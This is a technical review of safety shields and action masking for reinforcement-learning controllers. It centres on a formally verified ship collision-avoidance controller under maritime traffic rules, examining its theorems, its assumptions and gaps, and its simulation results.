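Stopping is a poor fallback in traffic because another ship can run into a stationary one. A state that is safe to remain in now may not be safe later, since its safety depends on where the other ship can go. Krasowski and colleagues write that they know of no straightforward way to give certain projection methods a safe end state among moving obstacles while keeping the guarantee that a safe action always exists. Krasowski and Althoff's emergency manoeuvre ensures that the ship always has a permitted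 action, but because the manoeuvre is unverified, that action may not be safe.

Combining two correct shields can also leave no permitted action. Suppose one shield keeps a ship clear of a rock to port and another keeps it clear of a rock to starboard. In a narrow channel, each may allow some action while no action passes both. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) solve this in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* by keeping only the actions that all the shields allow, then running the backward removal again on the result. The program can thus prepare one shield per obstacle and combine them as needed, so ten possible obstacles require 10 shields instead of one for each of the 1,024 combinations.

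Corsi and colleagues tested their method on a simulated robot that discovers obstacles as it moves. Preparing the shields took minutes. Adapting them took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step, which was up to five times faster than computing a new shield each time. The method treats everything beyond the robot's sensor range as unsafe, so the robot can always remain within the area it has observed. This works because the obstacles stand still, whereas at sea another ship can enter the observed area.

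### Masking, replacement and projection

In their survey (2022, revised 2023), Krasowski and colleagues distinguish three ways to apply a guard to the policy. Action masking removes the forbidden actions before the policy chooses. Action replacement lets the policy choose freely, then replaces a forbidden action with a safe one, either random or the fallback. Action projection executes the safe action closest to the proposed one, which is mainly useful for continuous commands such as rudder angles.

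For example, suppose that the ship is at d = 3 and speed 1, and that a partly trained policy slows down with a probability of 20 per cent, keeps its speed with 30 per cent and accelerates with 50 per cent. The guard forbids accelerating. Each method redistributes the 50 per cent differently:

| Method | Slow down | Keep speed | Accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Masking | 40% | 60% | 0% |
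| Replacement by a random safe action | 45% | 55% | 0% |
| Replacement by the fallback | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Projection | 20% | 80% | 0% |

Masking preserves the policy's relative preference among the safe actions, which is 2 to 3 here. Replacing unsafe actions with the fallback makes the ship slow down far more often during training than it would under the policy alone. Projection concentrates the chosen actions at the edge of the safe range.

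The methods also differ in what they require. Masking must check every action at every step, which means 49 checks for the ship of Krasowski and Althoff. The guard also has to verify a good number of them as safe, because a policy that may choose only one action has nothing to learn. Replacement needs only to check the proposed action and have one safe alternative ready. It also works with an already trained policy, and the policy needs no information about the guard. Projection requires a way to measure the distance between actions, as well as an optimisation problem that always has a solution. Krasowski and colleagues found that small numerical errors can make the problem unsolvable, in which case the controller needs a fallback.

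The comparison used two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a small four-rotor aircraft that flies in a vertical plane. Each method was tested with five learning algorithms and ten training runs for each algorithm. The guarded versions never violated the specification, while the unguarded ones still violated it late in training. On the aircraft task, replacement earned the highest average reward. This is weak evidence for choosing a method for ships, because neither task involves moving obstacles or traffic rules.

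### What the learning algorithm records

After each step, a learning algorithm typically records the state, the action, the next state and the reward, and it adjusts the policy using these records. If the policy proposes to accelerate and the guard makes the ship keep its speed, the programmer has to decide which action to record. Krasowski and colleagues list four options:

- The proposed action, with the reward that the executed action earned.
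- The proposed action, with the same reward minus a penalty for needing a correction.
- The executed action, with its reward.
- Two records, one for the proposed action with the penalty and one for the executed action.

With the first option, accelerating and keeping speed appear equally good, because both lead to the same next state and the same reward. The policy may therefore keep proposing to accelerate, which would put the ship at risk without the guard. A penalty discourages such proposals, but Alshiekh and colleagues note that the final policy may still make them. With either option, the guard has to stay in place after training.

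Recording the executed action is accurate, but on-policy algorithms assume that every recorded action came from the current policy, and a corrected action did not. In experiments by Krasowski and colleagues, recording the executed action lowered the reward with replacement, and they attribute much of this effect to an on-policy algorithm. The penalty gave the best results with both replacement and projection.

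Alshiekh and colleagues had obtained a different result in a grid of 15 by 9 cells, where a robot had to visit two areas while avoiding walls and a moving opponent. The learners with a penalty settled on a longer route than necessary. The best learner had no penalty and ranked three actions, and the shield executed the highest-ranked safe one. A penalty probably helps when the best behaviour stays well within the guard's limits and hurts when it stays close to them, because exploring near the limits then reduces the reward.

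Masking with a finite list of actions avoids the question, because the policy's choice is always the action that the ship executes.

A guard also changes which states the learning algorithm encounters. With fewer actions to try, guarded learners in the survey's experiments started with higher rewards and converged about as fast as unguarded ones or faster. But they never experienced the consequences of an unsafe action, and Krasowski and colleagues acknowledge that an unguarded learner may sometimes learn more about how the system moves. If the guard's model is wrong and the ship enters a state that the guard should have prevented, the policy will have had no practice getting out of it.

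### Shields for larger and continuous systems

The backward computation visits every state, so its running time depends on the number of states. Describing an encounter between two ships takes at least two numbers for their relative position, two for their headings and two for their speeds. If the program divides the range of each into 50 intervals, it must check 49 actions in each of 50⁶, or about 15.6 billion, cells. Halving the width of the intervals multiplies the number of cells by 64. Other methods of computing invariant sets have the same problem. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, which researchers combined with reinforcement learning as early as 2014, becomes infeasible beyond about four state variables, according to Krasowski and colleagues.

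A coarse grid takes less computation, but it makes the shield more cautious. The program tracks only which cell the ship is in, so it must allow for the worst position within that cell, and the uncertainty grows with each step. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that computes shields for hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden switches. In one example, a player must keep a bouncing ball in the air. The ball has only two continuous variables, height and velocity, but its grid has 1,430,000 cells, and with a coarser grid the tool may find no safe action.

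The tool reduces this table to 2,972 rectangular regions by merging neighbouring cells that allow the same actions, so that the shield can fit on a small onboard computer. Brorholt and colleagues made the shield even smaller by describing the ball with its energy and velocity instead of its height and velocity. They then needed only 1,300 cells, which the tool reduced to 79 regions.

The tool does not fully guarantee safety. Finding every cell that the ball can reach from a given cell is impossible in general for such systems, so the program simulates the motion from a few sample points in each cell. It can miss a transition and allow an unsafe action, so Brorholt and colleagues test the finished shield statistically. For the ball, none of 10,000 simulated runs failed, which puts the probability of failure below about 0.05 per cent at 99 per cent confidence. Corsi and colleagues also use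 a grid, but they over-approximate the possible movements from each cell. Their shield therefore never allows an unsafe action in the model, though the program may find no shield even when one exists.

Incomplete observations increase the computation needed to build a guard. A guard that cannot observe the whole state must allow for every state that fits its observations, and a system with n states has 2ⁿ − 1 nonempty sets of states. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) divides the model into connected parts so that a computer can work on their shields in parallel.

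Other researchers accept a small probability of failure. Goodall (2024) argues in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* that classical shields rely on assumptions too restrictive for complex environments, and uses an approximate model. The tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes the risk of each action in each state and blocks actions whose risk exceeds a threshold. In a test on slippery ground beside lava, learners with thresholds of 1 and 0.1 per cent rarely fell in, while an unguarded learner earned a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows for uncertainty in the probabilities themselves by letting an adversary choose them within limits.

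A small risk at each step adds up over a voyage. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) describes a shield, estimated from data, that keeps the system inside a set with a probability of at least 1 − ε at each step. If ε were 0.001, the guaranteed probability of staying inside the set for all forty decisions of the example crossing would be only 0.999⁴⁰, or about 96 per cent.

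A guard can also check the available actions only for the system's current state, instead of computing a table for all states in advance. Krasowski calls this online verification. The number of possible encounters then matters much less, but each check must finish before the next decision is due. Krasowski and Althoff verify the ship's actions this way.

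## How does the verified ship controller work, and what exactly was proved?

Krasowski and Althoff's controller verifies actions during operation. Every ten seconds, a program works out which traffic rule applies and which actions comply with it, and the policy may choose only from those actions. Krasowski's practical reason for this design is that verifying a finished policy in advance would require determining every traffic situation that could arise.

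The guarantee consists of two theorems. Theorem 1 concerns the program that decides which rule applies, and Theorem 2 concerns the ship when its learned controller runs under that program. Krasowski and Althoff released a first version of the paper in February 2024 and published the final version in *IEEE Transactions on Intelligent Vehicles* later that year.

### Five assumptions

The theorems depend on five assumptions:

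- The encounter takes place on the open sea, without traffic separation zones, signs or fixed obstacles.
- Only two ships are involved, and both are power-driven.
- The own ship moves exactly as its model predicts.
- The controller knows the other ship's current state without error.
- None of the collision-avoidance rules applies at the start.

The model of the own ship is simple. If x and y are its position, θ its heading and v its speed, and a dot stands for the rate of change, then

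ẋ = v cos θ, ẏ = v sin θ, θ̇ = ω, v̇ = a

The controller sets the turning rate ω and the acceleration a directly. The modelled ship therefore always moves in the direction its bow points, and it turns at the full rate as soon as it receives the command. A real container ship slides sideways in a turn, drifts with the current and takes time to respond to the rudder. At 0.012 radians per second, the modelled ship turns 27.5 degrees in 40 seconds. A ship that needed 12 seconds to begin turning would turn only 19 degrees in that time, less than the 20 that the rules require.

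Because no rule may apply at the start, the guarantee does not cover a guard that the crew switches on halfway through an encounter.

### Predicting where the other ship can go

The program computes the other ship's reachable set, which is the area the ship could occupy at each moment over the next 180 seconds, including moments between time steps. It assumes that the ship's acceleration is at most 0.045 metres per second squared and its speed at most 10 metres per second, and it accounts for the ship's hull at every possible heading. After 180 seconds, the ship can be up to 729 metres from its predicted position.

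The own ship needs no such allowance, because the program has its commands. An emergency begins when the own ship's straight track meets the area the other ship could occupy. In the crossing of two ships at 6 metres per second, this happens four to five minutes before the predicted collision if neither ship has reacted.

This prediction protects the ship only if its limits cover what real ships can do. Krasowski and Althoff state this condition and name a method for checking it, but do not report checking the two limits they chose. Krasowski notes that other traffic is generally harder to model than one's own vehicle because its future movements are more uncertain.

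The acceleration limit for the other ship looks low compared with the model of the own ship. A ship moving at speed v and turning at rate ω accelerates sideways at v × ω. In normal operation the policy may choose a turning rate of 0.018 radians per second, which at 6 metres per second gives a sideways acceleration of 0.108 metres per second squared, more than twice the limit for the other ship. If the other ship could turn like this, it could complete a right-angle turn in 87 seconds and then continue straight. It would then be about 1,160 metres from its predicted position 180 seconds after starting the turn, well outside the 729-metre disc.

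Either the model of the own ship is too agile or the limit for the other ship is too tight. The theorems remain true either way, because the limit is part of the definition of an emergency. But if the limit is too tight, the emergency manoeuvre may begin too late.

### Six states

The statechart keeps track of the own ship's current duty. It has six states, and the three for giving way share a row here:

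| State | When it begins | What the policy may choose |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | At the start, and when a collision course or an emergency has ended | Any regular action |
| Stand-on | The ships are on a collision course and the other ship must give way | Only to keep course and speed |
| Head-on, crossing, overtaking | The program predicts a lasting encounter in which the own ship must give way | The turns that begin a verified manoeuvre |
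| Emergency | The own ship's straight track meets the other ship's possible area | Only the emergency action |

The transitions between these states follow the priorities of the rules. A give-way state ends only when the collision course has ended or an emergency begins. Krasowski and Althoff's earlier rules, from 2021, allowed a crossing manoeuvre to end as soon as the encounter no longer counted as a crossing, even if the ships were still on a collision course.

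A regular action combines one of seven accelerations, from −0.048 to 0.048 metres per second squared, with one of seven turning rates, from −0.018 to 0.018 radians per second. This gives 49 pairs, so there should be 50 actions including the emergency action, but Krasowski and Althoff count 49. They also print two of the turning rates as 0.06 and −0.06, twice the ship's limit of 0.03. They almost certainly meant 0.006 and −0.006, which fit the even spacing of the other rates.

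In the stand-on state, the only permitted action keeps both course and speed, so the controller is stricter than the formal rule R6.

### The search for a give-way manoeuvre

When the own ship must give way, the program has to find turns that satisfy the rule. It builds manoeuvres out of 40-second segments, each with a constant turning rate and acceleration. A manoeuvre may last at most 200 seconds, the time R3 allows for leaving the collision course, so it has at most five segments.

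The opening turn must change the heading by at least 20 degrees within its own segment. A turn rate of 0.006 radians per second is excluded because it gives only 13.8 degrees. The other two rates give 27.5 and 41.3 degrees. The ship always turns to starboard in head-on encounters and crossings. When overtaking, it turns to port if the other ship's heading is further to the right than its own, and otherwise to starboard.

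A manoeuvre passes if the ships' hulls never overlap during it and the ships are no longer on a collision course when it ends. For this check, the program enlarges the other ship's length and width by two ship lengths. It also assumes that the other ship keeps its course and speed, which the law requires in a crossing or when that ship is being overtaken. In a head-on encounter, the other ship should also turn to starboard, so under this assumption the own ship turns further than it would otherwise need to.

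If the opening turn is not enough, the program adds another segment. The ship can either continue turning at the same rate or steer straight ahead while keeping its speed or accelerating. Once it steers straight, it must keep the same acceleration for the rest of the manoeuvre. The program extends all the sequences one segment at a time and stops as soon as at least one passes.

These restrictions keep the search small. If the ship can choose among four accelerations when it steers straight (zero and the three positive values), each opening turn leads to 5 two-segment sequences and 17 five-segment sequences. With all 49 regular actions available in every segment, there would be about 282 million five-segment sequences in total.

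In one crossing that illustrates the search, the other ship starts 2,550 metres ahead and 2,550 metres to starboard. The own ship travels at 6 metres per second. To leave the collision course, the ships must be on track to pass at least 700 metres apart, even if the own ship travels 1 metre per second faster or slower.

| Opening turn, at constant speed | Heading after 40 s | Closest approach at 6 m/s | Closest approach at 7 m/s | Passes? |
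|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.018 rad/s | 41° | about 1,200 m | about 1,100 m | Yes |
| 0.012 rad/s | 28° | about 810 m | about 670 m | No |

The faster turn passes after one segment. The slower one fails because of the speed margin, so the program extends it. Steering straight for the next 40 seconds does not help, whether or not the ship accelerates. Turning for another 40 seconds brings the heading to 55 degrees and the closest approach to about 1,480 metres, so that sequence passes. The policy may therefore choose either turn, but if it chooses the slower one, it must turn for the full 80 seconds unless the collision course ends earlier.

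### The emergency controller

In an emergency, the policy has no choice left, and a hand-written controller steers the ship in one of three modes.

The *stern* mode is for another ship that is almost astern and still relatively far away. The own ship accelerates for 60 seconds, which raises its speed by at most 2.9 metres per second, and then holds that speed. The program uses this mode only if the set-based prediction guarantees that accelerating will keep the ships apart for the next 180 seconds, provided the other ship stays within its assumed limits.

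The controller uses the *ahead* mode when another ship is within 45 degrees of the bow and its heading is within 45 degrees of directly opposite the own ship's. Steering for the other ship's stern would bring the ships head-on, so the own ship instead turns 90 degrees to the left or right, depending on the geometry. The turn takes 52 seconds at the ship's maximum rate. If the emergency continues after the own ship has moved more than three ship lengths from where the manoeuvre began, the controller switches to the base mode.

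In every other emergency, the *base* mode steers the own ship towards a point behind the other ship's stern. For a stand-on vessel in a crossing, this means turning to port, because the other ship is on its port side and heading across its bow. Rule 17 requires a stand-on vessel that chooses to act in a crossing to avoid this turn if circumstances allow. This restriction applies to early action rather than to the last-minute manoeuvre, but four or five minutes before a collision is arguably still early.

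In the ahead and base modes, a tracking controller reduces the ship's distance to a target point towards zero. It does the same for the squared sine of the angle between the ship's heading and the direction to that point. If the angle is more than about 33 degrees, the ship turns without changing its speed. Neither quantity measures the distance to the other ship, so even a proof that the ship reaches its target would not show that it avoids a collision on the way.

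Krasowski and Althoff do not claim to have verified this behaviour. For cars, aircraft and robots working near people, researchers have defined states in which the machine can safely remain indefinitely, and a verifier can check that an emergency manoeuvre ends in one. The COLREGs define no such state for ships, so a verifier could not make the same check here.

The formula for the end of an emergency contains an apparent misprint. In both the first and final versions of Krasowski and Althoff's paper, it requires the other ship to be *at most* two ship lengths away instead of more than two. The angles that should place the other ship behind the own ship also seem to be in the wrong order, because by the definition of a sector they describe the half of the sea ahead of the own ship. Taken literally, the formula would end the emergency while the other ship was close and in front. Krasowski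 and Althoff surely intended the condition as explained in their text, and the proofs do not depend on these details.

### Theorem 1: the statechart follows the rules

By Theorem 1, the statechart satisfies the formal rules R1 and R3 to R6, in their order of priority, if it starts in the no-conflict state. The proof goes through the rules one by one. No rule applies at the start, by assumption. When an emergency begins, the statechart enters the emergency state and leaves it only when the emergency is over, as R1 requires. When a collision course begins without an emergency, the statechart enters the state for the rule that applies and stays there until the duty ends or an emergency begins.

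This last step depends on a lemma that at most one of the four encounter types (stand-on, head-on, crossing and overtaking) can hold at a time. The definitions as printed allow the own ship to be both crossing and overtaking, although Krasowski and Althoff, who check all six pairs, argue that this is geometrically impossible. Suppose the own ship is heading north at 6.9 metres per second. The other ship is 1,650 metres away, 30 degrees to starboard, and heading 30 degrees to the left of north at 4 metres per second. They will collide after about 410 seconds. The encounter is a crossing because the other ship is to starboard and heading to the left. It also counts as overtaking because the own ship is approaching from 60 degrees off the line straight behind the other ship, within the limit of 67.5 degrees.

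The consequences are minor because, in every such overlap, the other ship's heading is further to the left than the own ship's, so both rules require the own ship to turn to starboard by the same amount and with the same deadline. The lemma would hold if the definition of a crossing excluded overtaking. That change would also agree with the COLREGs, under which the duty of an overtaking ship takes precedence.

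More seriously, some collision courses fit none of the encounter types. The proof also needs at least one type to hold whenever the ships are on a collision course, and the lemma does not show this. For example, suppose the other ship is 3,500 metres away and 4 degrees to starboard, moving at 4 metres per second while the own ship moves at 6. Its heading is 10 degrees from directly opposite the own ship's, angled towards the own ship's track, and the two will collide in just under six minutes. This isn't a crossing, because the other ship would have to be at least 5 degrees to starboard. It isn't a head-on encounter either, because the headings would have to be within 5 degrees of opposite.

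No formal rule applies, so the policy may choose any regular action until the emergency test detects the danger. Under the COLREGs, the own ship would have to give way whether this counted as a crossing or a head-on encounter. Theorem 1 still holds in this example only because the formulas give the ship no duty to violate. Fixing this would require changing the formulas, because no proof about the current ones can add the missing duty.

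R1 requires the emergency manoeuvre to continue until the emergency is over. In standard temporal logic, an "until" formula is false if that moment never comes. The proof shows that the statechart stays in the emergency state for as long as necessary, but it doesn't show that the emergency ever ends. Under the formula, the other ship counts as moving away only if the two headings differ by at least 90 degrees, so the emergency continues if that ship is following on the same course, even when it is falling further behind.

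### Theorem 2: the learned ship follows the rules

Theorem 2 states that the learned ship complies with the formal rules if the policy may choose only among the actions the program permits in the current state. The proof lists the permitted actions for each state and uses no property of the neural network. With no conflict, every regular action complies because no rule applies. In an emergency, the only permitted action is the emergency manoeuvre. In an encounter, the search supplies actions that begin compliant manoeuvres, and action masking ensures that the policy selects one of them.

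The theorem does not show that there is always an action to select. If no sequence has passed after five segments, the search returns an empty set. The statement that all permitted actions comply with the rules is then true but useless, because no actions are permitted. Krasowski and Althoff write that if the search tree is empty, the own ship is the stand-on vessel and can only keep its course and speed. That is correct when the tree is empty because the program never ran a search. But if a give-way vessel's search failed and the program followed the same instruction, the ship would hold its course when it was required to turn, until the emergency test was triggered.

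The same problem can arise after a successful search. The program verifies a manoeuvre on the assumption that the other ship keeps its course and speed. If the other ship slows down a little during the turn, the ships may still be on a collision course when the verified sequence ends. The policy is allowed to choose only continuations in the search tree, and none are left. The program could run a new search, but Krasowski and Althoff do not describe this case, and a new search might fail too. For a shield, an invariant set rules out this difficulty, but Theorem 2 has no counterpart to that set.

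A duty may also fail to begin, because the condition for a lasting crossing is true only just before the crossing starts. Suppose the other ship turns onto a collision course between two steps. The condition is false before the turn, because the program predicts no crossing, and false after it, because the crossing already exists. If the condition is read literally, the program does not enter the crossing state. The program could avoid this by recording that there was no crossing at the previous step, but the published description does not mention this.

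Theorem 2 is therefore best read as conditional on the program recognising the duty and finding a compliant manoeuvre, in which case the policy cannot choose anything else.

### Parameters that work against each other

The numbers in the formulas determine how often the program finds a compliant manoeuvre. Krasowski and Althoff tuned them by hand, and the published values can turn an ordinary encounter into an emergency.

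If the own ship follows another ship on the same course at 7 metres per second and the other ship moves at 6, the distance between them shrinks by 1 metre per second. The test for a collision course within 420 seconds therefore triggers when the ships are 420 metres apart. The emergency test triggers much earlier, at about 1,080 metres, because it adds 729 metres in case the other ship falls that far short of its predicted position, the 180 metres that the own ship gains in 180 seconds, and 175 metres for the two half-hulls. This is a quarter of an hour before the ships would touch if both kept their speed. The own ship therefore enters the base mode before the overtaking rule R5 applies. With these parameters, R5 can apply first only if the own ship is faster by more than about 3.8 metres per second, or 7 knots.

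This behaviour complies with the formal rules because R1 has priority over R5, and both theorems still hold. But a human officer would hardly call the situation an emergency, and the only unverified part of the controller is now operating the ship.

A similar conflict can occur in crossings. A give-way manoeuvre is complete once the ships will pass at 700 metres or more, including the speed margin. The emergency test can respond to a predicted passing distance of more than 800 metres, because it adds half the other ship's length to the 729 metres. So a ship can complete a verified turn and still enter the emergency state a few minutes later. Lowering the acceleration limit would reduce these false alarms, but that limit already seems low for a ship that turns sharply. Starting the encounters earlier would also help, but the ship would then spend more time on restricted actions.

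### Why the absence of collisions is not a theorem

Neither theorem states that the ships never collide. The learned ship satisfies R1 by carrying out "the emergency manoeuvre", which Krasowski and Althoff define as whatever their emergency controller does. This part of R1 is therefore true by definition and would remain true with a worse controller.

In the abstract of the paper's first version, Krasowski and Althoff wrote that their ship always complies with the formal rules in critical situations and "thus, never causes a collision". In the final version, they attribute both results to numerical evaluations. They also write that the verification ensures compliance with the encounter rules, whereas they observed the absence of collisions in simulation.

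A proof would have to show that the own ship can still escape from every situation in which an emergency can begin, whatever the other ship does within its limits. It would also have to define a state in which the own ship remains safe afterwards. Sailing away is not enough to keep it safe, because the model allows the other ship to travel at 10 metres per second and the own ship at no more than 9.5.

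## What happened when the guarded ship was tested?

The two theorems cover only compliance with the formal rules. Krasowski and Althoff ran the guarded ship in simulation, alongside ships without a guard, to find out whether it also reaches its destination and whether its unverified emergency manoeuvre prevents collisions.

### The encounters and the three policies

Dangerous encounters are rare in recorded traffic, so Krasowski and Althoff generated 2,000 at random. Each ship starts roughly 2,000 to 3,500 metres from the point of closest encounter, at 3 to 7 metres per second. The other ship follows a fixed, nearly straight track. The own ship must reach an area 400 metres long and 60 metres wide, about 4,500 metres from its start. A voyage ends when the own ship reaches this area, collides, stops, leaves the permitted waters or uses up its 170 time steps (just over 28 minutes).

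Krasowski and Althoff used 70 per cent of the encounters for training and kept the other 600 for testing. They trained three kinds of policy with the same learning algorithm:

- The *baseline* policy receives the collision penalty and the rewards for reaching the goal efficiently, but no reward term for the COLREGs.
- The *rule-reward* policy also receives a penalty that depends on the distance, direction and speed of the other ship. This is the usual way to teach a learned ship controller the traffic rules.
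- The *guarded* policy has the same reward as the rule-reward policy, but may choose only among verified actions. It also loses half a point for each step in which the emergency controller steers.

They trained each kind ten times from different random starting points, for three million steps each time.

By the end of training, all three kinds of ship reached the goal in about 90 per cent of voyages. The two unguarded kinds collided in about 5 per cent of training voyages, and this rate hardly changed as training went on. The guarded ship never collided in training, even early on, when its policy's choices were more or less random.

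### Results on the constructed encounters

After training, Krasowski and Althoff tested the policies on the 600 encounters they had held back. They ran the two unguarded kinds twice, once as trained and once with the guard switched on.

| Policy | Guard | Reached goal | Collided | Rule violations per voyage | Average voyage | Steps under emergency control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | 86.8% | 3.13% | 2.65 | 566 s | – |
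| Rule-reward | None | 90.7% | 2.85% | 2.24 | 544 s | – |
| Baseline | Added after training | 44.0% | 0% | 0 | 678 s | 10.06% |
| Rule-reward | Added after training | 47.6% | 0% | 0 | 702 s | 9.96% |
| Guarded | In training and testing | 86.3% | 0% | 0 | 647 s | 6.18% |

Assuming each of the ten policies sailed each encounter once, the baseline collided 188 times in 6,000 voyages and the rule-reward policy 171 times, so the extra penalty made little difference to safety.

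The violation figures for the two rules are not directly comparable, because Krasowski and Althoff count one violation for every ten-second step in which a ship breaks the stand-on rule, but only one for a whole encounter in which it fails to give way. A stand-on ship that swerves for a minute therefore counts as six violations.

Theorem 2 already predicts zero violations for the guarded ship, so this result mainly confirms that the program works as described. The count uses the same formulas as the guard, so it cannot detect violations of a duty that the formulas omit.

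The absence of collisions is more informative because no theorem guarantees it. The other ship never reacts, so it fails to give way whenever the own ship is the stand-on vessel. The emergency controller then normally has to resolve the encounter, and in these tests it always succeeded.

Comparison with the rule-reward policy, which had nearly the same reward, is the fairest measure of how much the guard worsens performance. The guarded ship reached its goal 4.4 percentage points less often, and its average voyage took 19 per cent longer. Krasowski and Althoff suggest that the guarded task is harder because the ship often has to complete an avoidance manoeuvre before it can steer freely again.

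### Why adding the guard later worked so badly

Switching on the guard for the unguarded policies after training eliminated their collisions but roughly halved how often they reached the goal. The guarded policy used the same guard and reached the goal in 86.3 per cent of voyages, so the problem must lie in how the unguarded policies responded to the guard.

Krasowski and Althoff's likely explanation is distribution shift, meaning that the policy encounters different situations in use than in training. A policy trained without the guard may learn to pass the other ship with a slight turn or a change of speed. The guard makes the ship turn by at least 20 degrees, and the emergency controller may turn it by 90. When the policy regains control, the ship has a position and heading that rarely or never occurred in training.

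Voyages with the late guard lasted only about 690 seconds on average, while a voyage that runs out of time lasts 1,700. Running out of time could therefore explain at most about half of the failures, even if every successful ship had sailed almost at top speed. In the other failures, the ship must have left the permitted waters or stopped.

Plausibly, the policy steers back towards its goal as soon as the guard releases it, which puts the ship back on a collision course. The guard would then force another turn to starboard, and each repetition would take the ship further from its goal. A policy trained with the guard would have learned to wait until the other ship had passed.

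The late guard also switched to the emergency controller more often, in about 10 per cent of steps compared with 6 per cent for the guarded policy. Training with the guard may not explain the whole difference, because only the guarded policy was penalised for emergency steps during training.

### Results on recorded traffic

Krasowski and Althoff also used the 49 critical encounters from recorded US traffic, in which the ships' paths crossed and the distance between them fell to 5,000 metres or less. In each, they replaced one ship with the own ship, starting about 2,000 metres before the closest approach, while the other ship repeated its recorded track.

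| Policy | Guard | Reached goal | Collided | Steps under emergency control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | 83.1% | 0.41% | – |
| Rule-reward | None | 84.7% | 0.41% | – |
| Baseline | Added after training | 78.3% | 0% | 2.35% |
| Rule-reward | Added after training | 82.4% | 0% | 1.84% |
| Guarded | In training and testing | 78.2% | 0% | 2.98% |

Here the late guard reduced goal-reaching by only 4.8 and 2.3 percentage points. The policy trained with the guard had the lowest goal-reaching rate and the most emergency steps, although none of its differences from the policies with a late guard were statistically significant.

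Krasowski and Althoff conclude that the recorded encounters were less critical. Without a guard, the ships broke the rules about 0.8 times per voyage, compared with more than twice in the constructed encounters. The collision rate of 0.41 per cent amounts to only two collisions in 490 voyages. The selection helps explain this, because two ships can cross paths within 5,000 metres of each other without ever being on a collision course. Also, if the recorded ship had given way to the original vessel, it repeated that manoeuvre in the simulation, so part of the encounter was already resolved.

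The guard intervenes less in easier encounters, so a policy trained without it has fewer interventions to handle. The experiment therefore supports training with the guard for traffic in which it will often intervene. For ordinary traffic on the open sea, these 49 cases show no advantage from training with the guard. The unguarded policies might still fail badly in a rare critical encounter, which is when the ship needs a guard.

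### Guarded training for drones, cars and other ships

Experiments with other vehicles also show that performance drops when the guard is added only after training, but the size of the drop varies widely. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) tested a safety filter, a guard that changes each proposed command as little as safety requires. A drone had to follow a figure-eight that extended slightly beyond the permitted space. In simulation, a policy trained without the filter earned 222 of 250 possible points when it flew without the filter and 200 when the filter was added. A policy trained with the filter earned 214.

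Much of this advantage disappeared when Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained an unfiltered policy with a well-chosen penalty for violations. That policy earned 210 points with the late filter. The pattern was similar on a real drone, where late filtering scored 264 out of 375 without a penalty and 312 with one, compared with 316 for filtered training. The filtered training also used safe starting positions and a penalty for corrections, so the filter alone may not account for the gain.

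Their simulation also showed that a policy trained with a filter can learn to rely on its corrections. When they removed the filter from the policy that had earned 214 points, its score fell to 31. A larger penalty for corrections prevented most of this loss, but the drone still violated its limits without the filter.

The loss was much larger in a test in *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), where a simulated car earns points by circling quickly without crossing the surrounding walls. The car scored 19.2 when its policy trained through the filter and 9.0 when it did not. On a simpler task, in which a point moves along a line, the difference was only about 4 per cent.

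Zhang and colleagues also trained a new policy from scratch with the finished filter, and it scored 18.5 on the car task. Only the policy had to adapt, so this result supports the idea that a policy needs practice with its filter. However, the results come from three training runs per method, and the filter is itself a learned network without a formal guarantee.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that guarded training need not reduce the reward a safe policy can earn. The proof assumes a perfect filter, which blocks an action only if it could take the system out of its largest safe invariant set, and treats that filter as part of the environment. A policy that always acts safely passes through the filter unchanged and earns the same reward as before. Conversely, any policy behind the filter behaves like some safe policy.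 The best reward achievable behind the filter therefore equals the best reward achievable by any safe policy, and a learning algorithm that finds the optimum will earn it.

The ship's guard does not meet this condition. It permits a stand-on ship only one action and searches only a small selection of give-way manoeuvres, so it may exclude better actions that are also safe. The theorem also compares the filtered policy only with other safe policies. An unguarded ship can sometimes reach its goal by breaking a rule, so part of the 4.4-point difference may result from obeying the rules rather than from a defect in the guard.

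In their own tests, Oh and colleagues trained simulated cars with a filter that checked a fallback manoeuvre before each action. The cars never violated their limits in training. On a circling task, they also learned faster and received more reward than cars without a filter, perhaps because they spent less time on attempts that ended at the wall.

In *Sim2Sea*, Cui, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used action masking to train a policy for steering a ship through crowded coastal waters. Their mask removes headings that would lead to a collision within a few control steps if both ships moved in straight lines. Masking roughly halved the training needed. With the mask, the ship reached its goal in 93 per cent of runs along a simulated coast and 90 per cent in a simulated port, compared with 83 and 77 per cent for a policy that learned the COLREGs through rewards. These percentages are rough because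 each trained policy had only ten test runs in each setting. Cui and colleagues did not test a mask added after training, so their results support training with a mask but do not show how much worse adding it afterwards would be.

Müller and colleagues try to improve the training encounters instead. Their program searches for encounters in which the current policy breaks a rule, then trains the policy on them. In simulations with two ships, the policy followed the rules more consistently after this training, but the method does not guarantee that it always will.

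### What the simulation left out

Krasowski and Althoff's simulator moves the own ship with the same equations the guard uses to predict its motion. Those equations ignore currents, sideways drift and slow steering, so the tests could not show how much these omissions matter.

In every constructed encounter, the other ship followed a fixed track regardless of what the own ship did. This is a demanding test when the other ship should give way and does not, but it leaves out the danger that both ships manoeuvre at once. Suppose the own ship is the stand-on vessel in a crossing and the emergency controller turns it to port to pass behind the other ship. This works if the other ship holds its course. If its crew belatedly follows the rules and turns to starboard, the ships turn towards each other.

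A later model, from *Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation* (Krasowski, Schärdinger and colleagues, 2025), could help to fill this gap by simulating ships that monitor one another and follow the traffic rules. When all the ships in a simulation used this model, none collided and about 97 per cent reached their goals. These ships would test a learned controller better than ships on fixed tracks. But they use the same formal definitions of an encounter as the guard and have no last-minute manoeuvre, so they would not behave like a crew that interprets the situation differently or reacts too late.

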